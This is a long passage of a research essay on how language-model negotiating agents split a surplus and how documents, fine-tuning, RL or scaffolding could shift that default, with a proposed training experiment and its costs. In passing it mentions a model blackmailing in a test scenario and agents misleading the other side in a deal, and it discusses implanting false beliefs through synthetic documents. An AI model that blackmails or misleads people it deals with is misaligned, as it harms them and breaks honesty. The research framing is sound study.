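The results were worse in the ultimatum game, which is closer to bargaining and was not in the training data. The agents had been trained on correctly calculated choices from a different game. In the ultimatum game, the proposer could offer an even split of 100 points or a smaller amount, and both players got 10 if the responder refused. Both target preferences imply accepting any offer above 10, but the self-interested agent accepted an offer of 20 only 14% of the time and the moral agent 26%, compared with 96% for the original GPT-4o. The self-interested agent never accepted an offer of 15.

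### From a preference to a split

Both of these agents had envy and guilt weights of zero, but those weights would determine a split. The calculation here is illustrative and does not come from Lu and colleagues. It sets κ to 0 and assumes that both sides get nothing without a deal.

Suppose the agent is offered a share s of the surplus, where s is less than half. The other side gets 1 − s, so the shortfall is 1 − 2s and the offer is worth s − α(1 − 2s) to the agent. This is better than no deal, which is worth zero, only if s is greater than α/(1 + 2α). The envy weight α therefore sets the smallest share the agent will accept. The table applies this to a seller with a cost of $60 and a buyer who will pay up to $100.

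| Envy (α) | Smallest acceptable share | Seller's lowest price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | $60.00 |
| 0.16 (estimate for people) | 12% | $64.85 |
| 0.5 | 25% | $70.00 |
| 1 | 33% | $73.33 |
| 2 | 40% | $76.00 |

Guilt matters when the agent can take more than half. Its share s is then worth s − β(2s − 1). If β is below 0.5, this value rises with s, so an agent free to choose its share would take everything. If β is above 0.5, the value falls with s, and the agent would take exactly half. Lu and colleagues estimated β at 0.61 from GPT-4o's choices before training, and their estimate for people is 0.24. The GPT-4o estimate fits Li and Shirado's finding that the model nearly always gives away half in the dictator game.

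A developer who wanted the agent to take 60% would need a penalty that grows faster than the gap. With a penalty of c(2s − 1)², the best share is 1/2 + 1/(8c), so a c of 1.25 gives 60%. The developer could then generate thousands of negotiations with different limits, calculate the right offer in each and check how closely the trained model's offers match. Pretraining documents don't allow this precision, because nobody can calculate in advance how far a thousand articles about fair dealing will move a price.

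The formula doesn't determine a concession rate, though. Two sellers with the same envy weight would refuse the same offers, but one might reach its lowest price in two rounds and the other in ten. The developer would have to add a penalty for delay or write the pace of the offers into the examples.

All four RL experiments gave a higher reward for a larger share, but a trainer who knows both sides' limits could instead target a particular split, for example by giving the highest reward for a 60% share and less for anything above or below it. The model would then gain nothing by misleading the other side once it had 60%, though doing so might still help it reach 60%.

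### Instructions and scaffolding

Prompts and scaffolding (software that controls how and when an agent calls its model) can change how an agent bargains without training it. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) compared both with fine-tuning.

The aim was for an agent to respond to one kind of threat exactly as it responds to another. For example, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory, or it will spend money on spreading rumours about the restaurant. An agent with a surrogate goal cares just as much about stopping the company from burning that amount of its own money as about stopping the rumours. The company can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success, and the restaurant suffers no harm if the company follows through. This is a kind of safe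 Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party better off whatever their original strategies were.

The target is easy to measure because the agent should give in equally often to an ordinary threat and to an equally costly threat to burn money. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios with both of these threats and a pointless one, such as a threat to spend the money on pineapple pizzas. They used 20 answers per threat to estimate how often the agent gave in. In early trials, even strong models gave in to pointless threats about as often as to ordinary ones, so the researchers had to add instructions against this before they could test anything else.

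They tried four methods:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trained the model on example answers to threats to burn money, chosen so that it would give in as often as it did to the matching ordinary threats. In two of the three versions, the examples were simply answers to the ordinary threats and never mentioned burning money.
- Scaffolding split the task into three separate calls to the model. The first checked for a threat to burn money, the second rewrote it as the matching ordinary threat, and the third answered the rewritten version without seeing the original.
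- A variant of the scaffolding used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

Fine-tuning and the three-call scaffolding worked about equally well, and both did much better than the prompt. Scaffolding had the fewest side effects. If the first call finds no threat to burn money, the unchanged model answers as usual. Prompting and fine-tuning had strong side effects in some tests and for some models. The tests included 1,216 situations where money might burn but no one made a threat, and questions on mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The fine-tuned model was GPT-3.5, and current models may follow a complicated prompt better.

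Other experiments also found prompts unreliable. Lu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to be self-interested or moral, and it still cooperated often, whatever the payoffs. Hua and colleagues prompted their untrained 4B model to infer what the other side wanted and predict its next move, and its average score over four games fell from 0.45 to 0.35. Training the model to imitate GPT-5.2's negotiations instead raised the score to 0.50, and to 0.55 when the examples included this kind of reasoning.

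For ordinary haggling, scaffolding could be simpler than in the threat experiment. A program could store the reservation value and calculate each offer from a formula, so that the model only writes the message. This would set the concession rate exactly, and the developer could change it at any time without retraining. The model could still undermine the offers in its messages, for example by hinting that the client can pay more. The program also helps only if it detects that a negotiation is taking place, which is harder when an agent is agreeing a delivery date by email than when it is buying a bicycle.

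Scaffolding doesn't change the model's default, so anyone who uses the model without it gets the old behaviour. That may not matter to a company that only wants its own sales agent to bargain differently, but a developer that wants to change how its model bargains for millions of users would need pretraining documents or direct training on negotiation.

### How far the training reaches

Direct training seems to carry over mainly to similar negotiations. Hua and colleagues' Craigslist training raised the model's score in a second price game from 0.17 to 0.49 but slightly lowered its job-interview score. Training on the second price game lowered the job-interview score from 0.48 to 0.37. Training a model to schedule meetings lowered its Craigslist score from 0.32 to 0.17.

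Tabacof and Joglekar left one type of deal, a used-car sale, out of training, then used it to compare eight trained models with their untrained versions. Only two showed a clear gain, although with 128 negotiations per model the test could have missed small gains. In contrast, training on Anthropic's documents about Claude's constitution reduced blackmail in a scenario that neither the documents nor the constitution mentioned. Training on documents may therefore change behavior in more situations than direct training does, but with less control over what changes in each.

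A developer can cover more kinds of negotiation by training one model on several in turn. Hua and colleagues did this with all six games and found that the order mattered. The final model averaged 0.63 across the games, about the same as GPT-4.1, when training started with scheduling, and 0.56 when it ended with scheduling.

RL on negotiation also takes more compute than training on documents, because the model has to generate every negotiation it learns from. Miceli-Barone and colleagues used 1,024 negotiations per training step, and a full run took up to 192 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model. Kumar and colleagues trained a model four times as large on their documents about motives in 22 to 30 hours on one GPU, not counting the time spent generating the documents.

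## Which way a default should be moved, if at all

A developer who can move a bargaining default still has to choose a direction. A simple game shows why neither a softer nor a tougher default is safe.

### Demanding 40, 50 or 60

In the Nash demand game, which Affonso gave to language models, both players get nothing if their demands add up to more than the total, here 100. Suppose a fraction q of opponents demand 60 and the rest demand 40 or 50. A player who demands 50 gets it unless the opponent demands 60, so the player averages 50(1 − q). A player who demands 40 always gets 40. Lowering the demand from 50 to 40 therefore raises the player's average only when q is above 0.2. It also gives 60 to each opponent who demands 60, who would have got nothing against a player demanding 50.

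Demanding 60 succeeds only against opponents who demand 40. If q is 0.1, a demand of 50 earns 45 on average, so demanding 60 earns more only if more than 75% of opponents demand 40. The table gives average earnings against three groups of opponents.

| Opponents | Demanding 40 | Demanding 50 | Demanding 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% demand 50, 10% demand 60 | 40 | 45 | 0 |
| 70% demand 50, 30% demand 60 | 40 | 35 | 0 |
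| 80% demand 40, 10% demand 50, 10% demand 60 | 40 | 45 | 48 |

The first and last rows could show the same market before and after a developer with an 80% share lowers its model's demand from 50 to 40. Demanding 60 used to earn nothing and is now the most profitable choice, so other developers have a reason to make their models demand more.

Raising demands causes a different problem, which is that more negotiations fail. If parties meet at random, and 10% of them demand 60 while the rest demand 50, 81% of negotiations succeed. If 30% demand 60, only 49% succeed.

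The right direction thus depends on q. Nobody has measured q in a real market, and it would change as models change. Real bargaining is more forgiving than this game, because a party can lower a demand that the other side refuses. But a party known for doing so gives its opponents a reason to hold out.

### Copies, other models and people

Developers often test a negotiating model in self-play, against copies of itself. Self-play can reveal failed deals but not whether other negotiators could exploit the model, because whatever one copy gives up, the other gains. The model's average share across both roles is always half of what the copies divide, however readily it concedes.

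In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested nine models from three companies in 9,840 negotiations over the quantity and price of a supply contract. In self-play, buyers took an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. As a seller against other companies' flagship models, Qwen's flagship kept only 27% of the surplus, while Google's kept 48%. Liang and Xu describe the Qwen flagship as highly capable, so its weakness as a seller seems to come more from style than ability.

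Copies may also find it easier to agree. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) had 23 open models play five rounds of the demand game over a dollar, in all 276 possible pairings, including each model with itself. Pairs whose internal representations of text were more alike earned more. Complete similarity predicted earnings 14% to 30% higher than no similarity, depending on the text used to measure similarity. The link held after the researchers controlled for how far apart the two models' demands were. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a default that works well among copies could fail more often with other models.

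Developers cannot retrain the people who bargain with a model, and those people talk to one another, so a tactic that works against a widely used model could spread quickly. Qian and colleagues warn that agents which concede too readily invite exploitation, while those which take too much may be rejected and mistrusted. In Kumar and colleagues' study, both the original and the prosocial models kept sending money to known exploiters.

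### Better outcomes with the same demands

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, proposes leaving demands unchanged, warning that lower demands make a party easier to exploit and higher ones make conflict more likely. The agenda sets out plans for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems. In one of the agenda's examples, two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource before either can see that the other has done the same. Making these commitments revocable might not help, because each AI would expect the other to exploit that by demanding more.

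The agenda favours safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), which leave every party better off whatever strategies they started with. In one kind, simulated conflict, the parties bargain as they would have anyway, but if they fail to agree, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

Another kind is the surrogate goal, which Oesterheld and colleagues tested in language models. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished 2016 work by Oesterheld and the name to a 2017 blog post by Tobias Baumann. If the agent gives in equally often to harmful and harmless threats of the same cost, a threatener has no reason to prefer the harmless one. DiGiovanni therefore suggests that the agent be slightly more willing to give in to harmless threats. For example, it might be as likely to give in to a threat to burn $100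 as to a threat to spend $101 on negative advertising, so the threatener saves a dollar by threatening to burn money. For this to work, the threatener has to believe that the agent will respond this way.

The mathematics shows how a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) can leave behaviour unchanged. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses a version of the game of chicken in which each player dares or swerves. Each gets −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. Each may expect the other to swerve, so they can't agree on what would happen by default or which fixed deal would improve on it.

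In this version, one player has a third action that raises the total to 8 but leaves that player with nothing, so that player doesn't use it by default. By committing to use it in some cases and to make payments to each other, the players can replace every payoff v with 0.5v + 2.5. The −9 becomes −2, the 1 becomes 3, the 3 becomes 4 and the 5 stays 5. This halves the differences between payoffs, so the incentives to dare or swerve stay in proportion and the players should choose as before. Neither player does worse, and they don't have to agree on who would have swerved.

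However, not every game has such an improvement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's theorem implies that the demand game above has none, even with payments. The 50–50 and 60–40 deals already use the whole 100, so the only payoff that can rise is the zero for failure, and raising that alone changes the incentives. Suppose 70% of opponents demand 40, 20% demand 50 and 10% demand 60. Demanding 50 earns 45 on average and demanding 60 earns 42. If a failed negotiation gave each side 30 instead of nothing, demanding 50 would earn 48 and demanding 60 would earn 51. A player would then do better by demanding 60, which would leave an opponent who demands 50 with 30 instead of 50.

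Protection against a loss encourages people to risk it, which economists call moral hazard. DiGiovanni expects parties to accept an SPI only if it doesn't encourage the other side to demand more. One proposed condition is that each agent demands what it would have demanded if the other side hadn't taken part. This may be too weak, because an agent that demands 60% whether or not the other side takes part might have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the other side would refuse.

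Sauerberg and Oesterheld also offer a way to keep the incentives intact. Beforehand, an outsider pays the parties a fixed price, which they share, for the right to whatever value their demands would have wasted. The parties then always carry out the most valuable joint outcome and hand over that value in money. Incompatible demands still leave them with nothing from the deal itself, so they have no new reason to demand more, but they keep the outsider's payment. This needs binding contracts and a buyer, which is a lot to arrange for a small sale such as a second-hand bicycle.

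The parties may also disagree about which SPI to adopt. In randomly generated games, allowing payments made SPIs much more common but tended to make this choice harder. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies agents that propose improvements only after their original strategies have failed to produce an agreement. According to DiGiovanni's agenda, each such agent would choose to take part under certain conditions, but one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it offers a fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

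### Documents about safe Pareto improvements

DiGiovanni mentions putting good resources about SPIs in training data as a very simple step AI companies could take. These documents would explain a way of reasoning without recommending any split. DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use SPIs anyway, but worries that AIs or people might first make hasty commitments that rule SPIs out.

For the same reason, the agenda includes plans to test models for narrow failures, such as endorsing an irreversible commitment without considering alternatives, misdescribing what an SPI does, or rejecting an SPI because of confused reasoning about the other side's incentives. DiGiovanni focuses on these instead of broad bargaining behaviour partly because even well-meant interventions could have large and harmful side effects. The demand game also supports this focus, because demanding 50 is a mistake only against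 some opponents, while misunderstanding a commitment is a mistake against any of them.

The earlier experiments give this proposal some support, since documents seem better at teaching a model facts than at changing the offers it makes. They also suggest a risk that documents about surrogate goals, which would have to describe many threats, could make threats more salient to the model. In OpenAI's experiment, documents with opposite messages had similar effects on most chat tests, perhaps because both made the subject more salient. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports first tests of whether models make commitments that rule out SPIs, but no trial of training documents. It also reports that very limited capacity is slowing the work.

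Even if the documents worked, they wouldn't change how the surplus is split, so they wouldn't help a seller whose agent habitually gives all of it to the buyer.

### Shared standards of fairness

The best argument for moving models' default splits is that a shared standard makes their demands compatible. If everyone demands 50 percent, every negotiation succeeds, and a player who switches to 60 or 40 does worse. A developer with a large market share, or several developers acting together, might be able to establish such a standard.

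It is harder to agree on what the standard should be. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes a game with two possible agreements. One is worth 4 to the first player and 1 to the second, and the other is worth 2 to each. If the players don't agree, both get nothing. Maximising the total favours the first agreement, and helping the worse-off player favours the second. Tossing a coin between them gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, and because the product of these is the largest possible, the coin toss satisfies the Nash standard. All three principles are impartial, and reasonable people could defend any of them.

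Stastny and colleagues then trained small reinforcement-learning agents separately and had them play together. In games like this one, cooperation fell slightly when the agents had learned the same standard and sharply when they had learned different ones. So two developers who each teach a view of fairness they sincerely hold could produce models that fail to agree.

Agents that could switch between standards of fairness did better, and failed to coordinate only when they had no standard in common. But when a flexible agent met one that accepted only a single standard, the flexible agent ended up following that standard. Documents could describe several standards and when people use each, but a model that learned them all might be exploitable in the same way. Safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) avoid this problem because the parties don't have to agree on a fair split, although they still have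 to agree on an SPI.

The case for removing differences between roles is stronger. Few people would defend giving buyers 70% of the surplus just because they are buyers. A developer could aim for the same share in both roles by raising what the model demands as a seller and lowering what it demands as a buyer. But other companies' buyers might still expect 70%, so more deals could fail until they adjust.

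### Whose interests a softer default serves

When an agent acts for a client, a softer default gives away the client's money. If a deal creates a surplus of $40, lowering the client's share from 50% to 40% costs the client $4. The other party gains that $4, so a developer with customers on both sides might see no overall loss, but the client hired the agent to represent only the client's side.

Liang and Xu examined whether agents advance their clients' interests and found that the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with at most 0.6% for the stronger ones. Documents that praise accommodation could make such mistakes more common, so anyone testing these documents should check whether the model still respects its client's reservation value.

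Training models to bargain more softly would probably hurt people with cheaper agents most, because it would add to a disadvantage they already have. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) found that stronger models consistently took more from weaker ones, and *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) warns that users of less capable agents face significant losses.

Some clients would still want a softer agent. A supplier may care more about next year's order than this year's price, and where more than a fifth of opponents demand 60, conceding earns more even in the short run. But the client is more likely than the developer to know whether either condition holds, which is a reason to let the client decide.

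Instructions can have a large effect. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the patience levels stated in the prompts accounted for 90% of the explained variation in the split. But those levels were exact numbers that both sides knew. A general instruction to bargain hard had little effect in Anthropic's marketplace.

Clients can't override a default they don't know about, and training documents are harder for them to inspect than a prompt. A developer that makes its model bargain less hard so that markets run more smoothly should therefore tell clients what the default is and how to change it. A human broker who quietly favoured the other side would be failing the client, even if the deals were fairer.

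## An experiment on bargaining itself, with its cost

No published study appears to have trained a language model on documents about negotiation and then measured how it divides a surplus. The nearest design is the ship-dispatch experiment of Baines and colleagues, which compares documents about two opposed rules with unrelated text, in amounts from 1 million to 1 billion tokens. But its dispatchers choose a crew and never make an offer. In *GNOME*, Deshpande, Sinha and colleagues (2024) produced synthetic negotiations by having Llama 3 70B move human ones into new settings (a bicycle sale became the sale of a Victorian armchair). They then trained models to label the strategy behind each remark, not to negotiate.

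Lewis, Yarats and colleagues had earlier trained small neural networks only on conversations in which people divide books, hats and balls (*Deal or No Deal?*, 2017). When the networks negotiated with people, they averaged 4.7 points out of 10 and the people averaged 5.8. The researchers call the networks "overly willing to compromise". Part of the reason may be that there are few ways to write "deal" and many ways to write a counter-offer, so accepting is often the single most likely reply for a model to produce, even when most people would have refused.

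Sampling settings can exaggerate this. Suppose a model gives a 40% probability to accepting and 10% to each of six counter-offers that begin with different words. Lewis and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which squares each probability and rescales the results, so the probability of accepting would rise from 40% to 73%. A bargaining test should use a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, or at least the same temperature for every model.

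The experiment proposed here would train copies of one model on different texts and then have them bargain.

### Five kinds of training text

Each copy starts from the same open base model with 32 billion parameters and trains on 41 million tokens of one kind of text. This is about 10 million unique tokens repeated four times, the same number of passes that Baines and colleagues used.

| Arm | Training text |
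|---|---|
| Real negotiation | Transcripts and web passages in which people bargain |
| Even splitters | Articles, reports and stories about AI agents that settle for half the surplus and give up 10% of their room per round |
| Hard bargainers | The same documents, but the agents hold out for 65% and give up 5% per round |
| Neutral | Documents about the same agents and firms that cover scheduling and invoices |
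| Chats | Conversations in which the assistant bargains as the hard bargainers do |

Suppose a seller has a cost of $60 and opens at $100. The even splitter lowers the price by $4 per round and sells at $80 after five cuts. The hard bargainer lowers it by $2 per round and sells at $86 after seven. Both open at the same price, so the documents differ only in how the agents concede after that.

A generator would write the even, hard and neutral versions of each document from one outline, as in the matched corpora of Kumar and colleagues. For the chats, a program would calculate the offers and a language model would write the words around them. The 41 million tokens should count only the assistant's replies, since the model learns only from those. If the rest of each chat counted too, the chat arm could end up with far less text to learn from than the other arms, as it did in the animal-compassion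 study.

The two sets of descriptions contain no sequences of offers, which will probably weaken them. Baines and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on 50 million tokens about their charter. The model followed the charter 65% of the time when about half of the documents included a worked case, 37% when none did, and 22% after training on unrelated text. Description alone therefore produced about a third of the gain. An experimenter who can fund a sixth arm should use it to test the hard-bargainer documents with deals added that are worked through offer by offer.

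No arm of the experiment filters out negotiation text, because filtering would require pretraining a new model for every run and because Tice and colleagues gained little from filtering when they had also added documents.

### How little human bargaining there is

There are three main corpora of people bargaining in English. Lewis and colleagues collected the first. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) added CraigslistBargain, and in *CaSiNo* (Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021), pairs of people bargain as neighbours at a campsite. Each corpus's approximate size is its number of conversations multiplied by their average length.

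| Corpus | What people bargain over | Conversations | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal | Five to seven books, hats and balls | 5,808 | 290,000 words |
| CraigslistBargain | The price of something in a real advertisement | 6,682 | 950,000 tokens |
| CaSiNo | Nine packages of food, water and firewood | 1,030 | 260,000 tokens |

Together, the conversations contain about 1.5 million tokens. Dolma, an open pretraining corpus cited in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), has three trillion, or two million times as many. Filling the real-negotiation arm from these conversations alone would require repeating each one 27 times, and the model might memorise them, so most of the arm's text would have to come from the web.

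Only two of the corpora let an experimenter calculate what a split is worth. In CaSiNo, each package is worth 5, 4 or 3 points depending on the person's priorities, and walking away is worth 5 points. In one conversation, a camper who most wanted water took all the water and one package of food, worth 19 points, and the other took the rest, worth 22. By trading, both did better than the 18 points each would have received from dividing every kind of package evenly. In Deal or No Deal, both sides get zero points if they fail to agree.

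CraigslistBargain gives the buyer a target price but no limit, and it doesn't specify the seller's cost. In one conversation, a television listed at $275 sold for $225 to a buyer whose target was $192. That is 60% of the way from the listing price to the target, but the seller also agreed to deliver the television.

None of these datasets is a natural sample of how people bargain. Chawla and colleagues first showed participants a video that advised them to start with high offers. He He and colleagues encouraged participants to embellish the goods and propose side deals. Lewis and colleagues paid 15 cents per conversation, plus a 5-cent bonus for a maximum score. A model trained on these conversations might learn the habits of coached or hurried crowd workers.

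Relying on a single corpus would be riskier still. Deshpande and colleagues trained a model called DeBERTa to label bargaining strategies in one corpus and tested it on another. Its average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.59 to 0.25. Although this experiment tested labelling rather than bargaining, a habit learned from campsite trades may transfer just as poorly to negotiations over price.

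### Claims that a document denies

A model can absorb a claim from a document that says the claim is false. Baines and colleagues cite *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that models learn imperfectly from documents containing negations. Even when documents are marked as fiction at both the beginning and the end, models trained on them identify the claims as fictional only about 9% of the time.

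This matters because writers naturally describe a hard bargainer by contrast. A sentence such as "Unlike older agents, it does not split the difference", or an article debunking the myth that software always accepts the first offer, could strengthen the association between AI agents and the behavior being denied. The documents should state what the agents do, and a search for words like "not", "never", "myth" and "unlike" would find many of the sentences that need rewriting. The neutral documents need the same check, because "these agents do not haggle" could also strengthen the association between agents and haggling.

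In the dispatch experiment, a final judge model recalculated every worked example and rejected any document in which an invented detail decided the outcome. For bargaining, the judge should recalculate each split and concession rate, and reject stories in which an agent wins because of luck or a rival's bankruptcy.

### Beliefs without depth

A model may repeat what the documents say about AI agents without using it, a difference Slocum and colleagues call belief depth. They tested whether a model uses an implanted claim in tasks that don't mention it, whether it defends the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity represents the claim the way it represents true statements. One of their models, trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law, used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated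 it.

Implausible facts were the hardest to implant deeply. The probability that the original model gave to a false answer predicted fairly well how deeply training would implant it. An experimenter should therefore measure the probability that the original model gives to each claim about agents, and adjust the claims until these probabilities are about equal. Otherwise, the hard-bargainer documents might fail only because the model gave the 65% claim a lower probability than the 50% claim.

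The same kinds of test work for bargaining:

- A direct question asks how AI agents usually divide a surplus.
- An indirect question asks for an estimate that depends on the answer, such as how many offers a company's sales agent sends in 1,000 negotiations. The hard-bargainer documents imply about 7,000 and the even-splitter documents about 5,000.
- A challenge tells the model that its recent training contained something false, then repeats the questions.

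These tests can't replace measuring offers, since the forecasts made by the models in Kumar and colleagues' study did not predict what those models sent. They do help interpret a null result. If the split doesn't move, a shallow belief means the documents failed to teach the claim, and a deep belief means the model learned it but doesn't apply it when bargaining.

Slocum and colleagues implanted only factual beliefs and did not test moral ones. The documents should therefore state that agents settle for half, which is a factual claim, and leave out whether half is fair.

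### What to measure

Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, give formulas for the buyer's share of the surplus and for how far the buyer moves the seller:

buyer's share = (buyer's limit − price) / (buyer's limit − seller's cost)

movement = (seller's opening price − price) / (seller's opening price − seller's cost)

If the buyer's limit is $100, the seller's limit is $60, and a seller who opened at $95 sells at $80, the buyer's share is 50% and the movement is 43%. Dividing the movement by the number of rounds gives the seller's average concession rate, which is 8.6% per round over five rounds. Oh and colleagues keep the share between 0 and 1. A test of defaults should allow values outside that range, because a share of 110% means the seller sold below cost.

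An average can hide erratic offers. In one of their negotiations, a GPT-4o mini buyer offered $480, dropped to $475 and then $450, and returned to $480, for a net concession of zero. The experiment should count such reversals separately. It should also record how far each offer moves right after a rejection, because Hua and colleagues found that their untrained model often conceded too much when it met resistance.

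Opening conditions need to be the same for every arm. As a buyer, Gemini 1.5 Pro paid $445 on average for a camera when the seller opened at $550, $432 when the seller opened at $520, and $423 when the buyer made the first offer. Each model should play both roles and make the first offer in half of its negotiations.

The experiment should report how often negotiations fail as well as how completed deals are split, because the split alone can be misleading. Lewis and colleagues added reinforcement learning and a form of planning to networks trained by imitation. Against people, the new version averaged 8.0 points per completed deal, compared with 6.2 for the imitation-only version. But it completed only 57% of its negotiations, compared with 77%, so its average across all negotiations was 4.6 points, compared with 4.7. The experiment should also include some negotiations in which no price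 suits both sides, to test whether a model walks away when it should.

The models should face scripted opponents that behave identically in every arm, to test whether a default is exploitable. One opponent could demand 80% and never concede, while another could lie about its limit and concede only when the model does. The results should include both what the model earned and how often it conceded, because conceding can earn the model more in a single deal but invites exploitation.

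Liang and Xu propose tripling the surplus as another check. They reason that a strategic agent would bargain harder for more money, whereas a habit from training would produce about the same percentage. A changed percentage would show that the default depends on the stakes, but an unchanged one would be weaker evidence of habit than they suggest, because the Nash bargaining solution also splits the surplus equally whatever its size when each side simply values money.

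One-shot games would add little to the experiment's cost. Zhang and colleagues publish short prompts that the model answers with a single whole number, such as the smallest acceptable share of $100. The experiment should also test the models on posted prices, debts and legal rights, where any offer to compromise is a mistake.

Many models will need some training before they can take these tests. In the dispatch experiment, between 42% and 79% of answers from the larger Gemma 3 and GLM controls were unreadable before task training. Training on example negotiations would fix this, but it would also teach the model a particular split. A short stage of RL that rewards offers only for correct formatting would be safer.

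### How many training runs

Two copies of a model trained on the same documents with different random seeds will bargain somewhat differently. If their shares of the surplus have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the number of runs needed per arm to detect a given shift is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / shift)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. For a shift of 3 points, n is 2 × 7.84 × (2/3)², or about 7, which a correction for small samples raises to 8. On a $40 surplus, 3 points is $1.20 per deal.

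The standard deviation of 2 is an assumption, and it may be too low. Baines and colleagues trained four Gemma 3 27B controls on different amounts of unrelated text, then on the same task examples. The controls followed the charter between 26% and 43% of the time, with a standard deviation of about 8 points. Choosing a crew is a different task from bargaining, and the amount of text may have affected these rates, although none of the text was about dispatching.

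| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per arm to detect 3 points | Smallest shift that 7 runs can detect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 7 | 3 points |
| 4 points | 28 | 6 points |
| 8 points | 112 | 12 points |

The experimenter should train the seven neutral copies first, since the experiment needs them anyway, and use them to estimate the variation. The estimate would still be rough. If the standard deviation across the seven were 2, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 4.4.

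Running more negotiations per model won't reduce this variation. If a single model's share has a standard deviation of 25 points across negotiations, 1,000 negotiations already estimate its average with a standard error of about 0.8 points. Further money is better spent on more seeds.

The experimenter should also name one main measure in advance. Comparing four arms with the neutral one on five measures makes 20 comparisons, and on average one of them would pass a 5% test by chance.

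### What it would cost

Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so one run on an arm's own text needs

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (41 × 10⁶) ≈ 8 × 10¹⁸ operations

An H100 GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in about 5.5 hours. A realistic run also includes an equal amount of ordinary text to protect the model's other abilities. Chat fine-tuning follows, for which Baines and colleagues used about 100 million tokens.

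| Training text | Tokens | H100-hours per run | H100-hours for 35 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm's own text | 41 million | 5.5 | 191 |
| Ordinary text | 41 million | 5.5 | 191 |
| Chat fine-tuning | 100 million | 13.3 | 467 |
| Total | 182 million | 24.3 | 849 |

These estimates are low. The same formula gives about 15,800 GPU-hours for each model that Tice and colleagues trained from scratch, but each took about 20,000. It gives 5.7 hours for the training runs of Kumar and colleagues, which took 22 to 30 hours on one GPU. The 35 runs would therefore take between 1,100 and 4,500 GPU-hours, or about $3,300 to $13,500 if an H100 rents for $3 an hour.

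Writing the text is cheap by comparison. The three sets of documents and the chats total about 41 million unique tokens. Slocum and colleagues paid $80 for 20 million tokens, and at that rate the text would cost about $160, not counting rejected drafts and the judge's checks.

Repeating every measure after RL would cost far more than everything else in the experiment. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' negotiation training took up to 192 GPU-hours per full run for an 8-billion-parameter model. If the time grows in proportion to model size, a 32-billion-parameter model would take up to 768 GPU-hours per run, and 35 runs would take about 27,000. Running RL on only the even, hard and neutral arms would reduce the total to about 16,000 GPU-hours, or $48,000, for each kind of reward.

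The most informative rewards would be profit from negotiation and correct code. Training for profit tests whether the documents' effect lasts when the reward directly affects how the two sides divide the gains, and training for correct code tests whether it lasts through training unrelated to bargaining. After training for profit, the tests should include deals with several terms and record what both sides gain. When Tabacof and Joglekar trained their two larger seller models for profit, 75% to 81% of the improvement came from terms like price, where one side's gain is mostly the other's loss.
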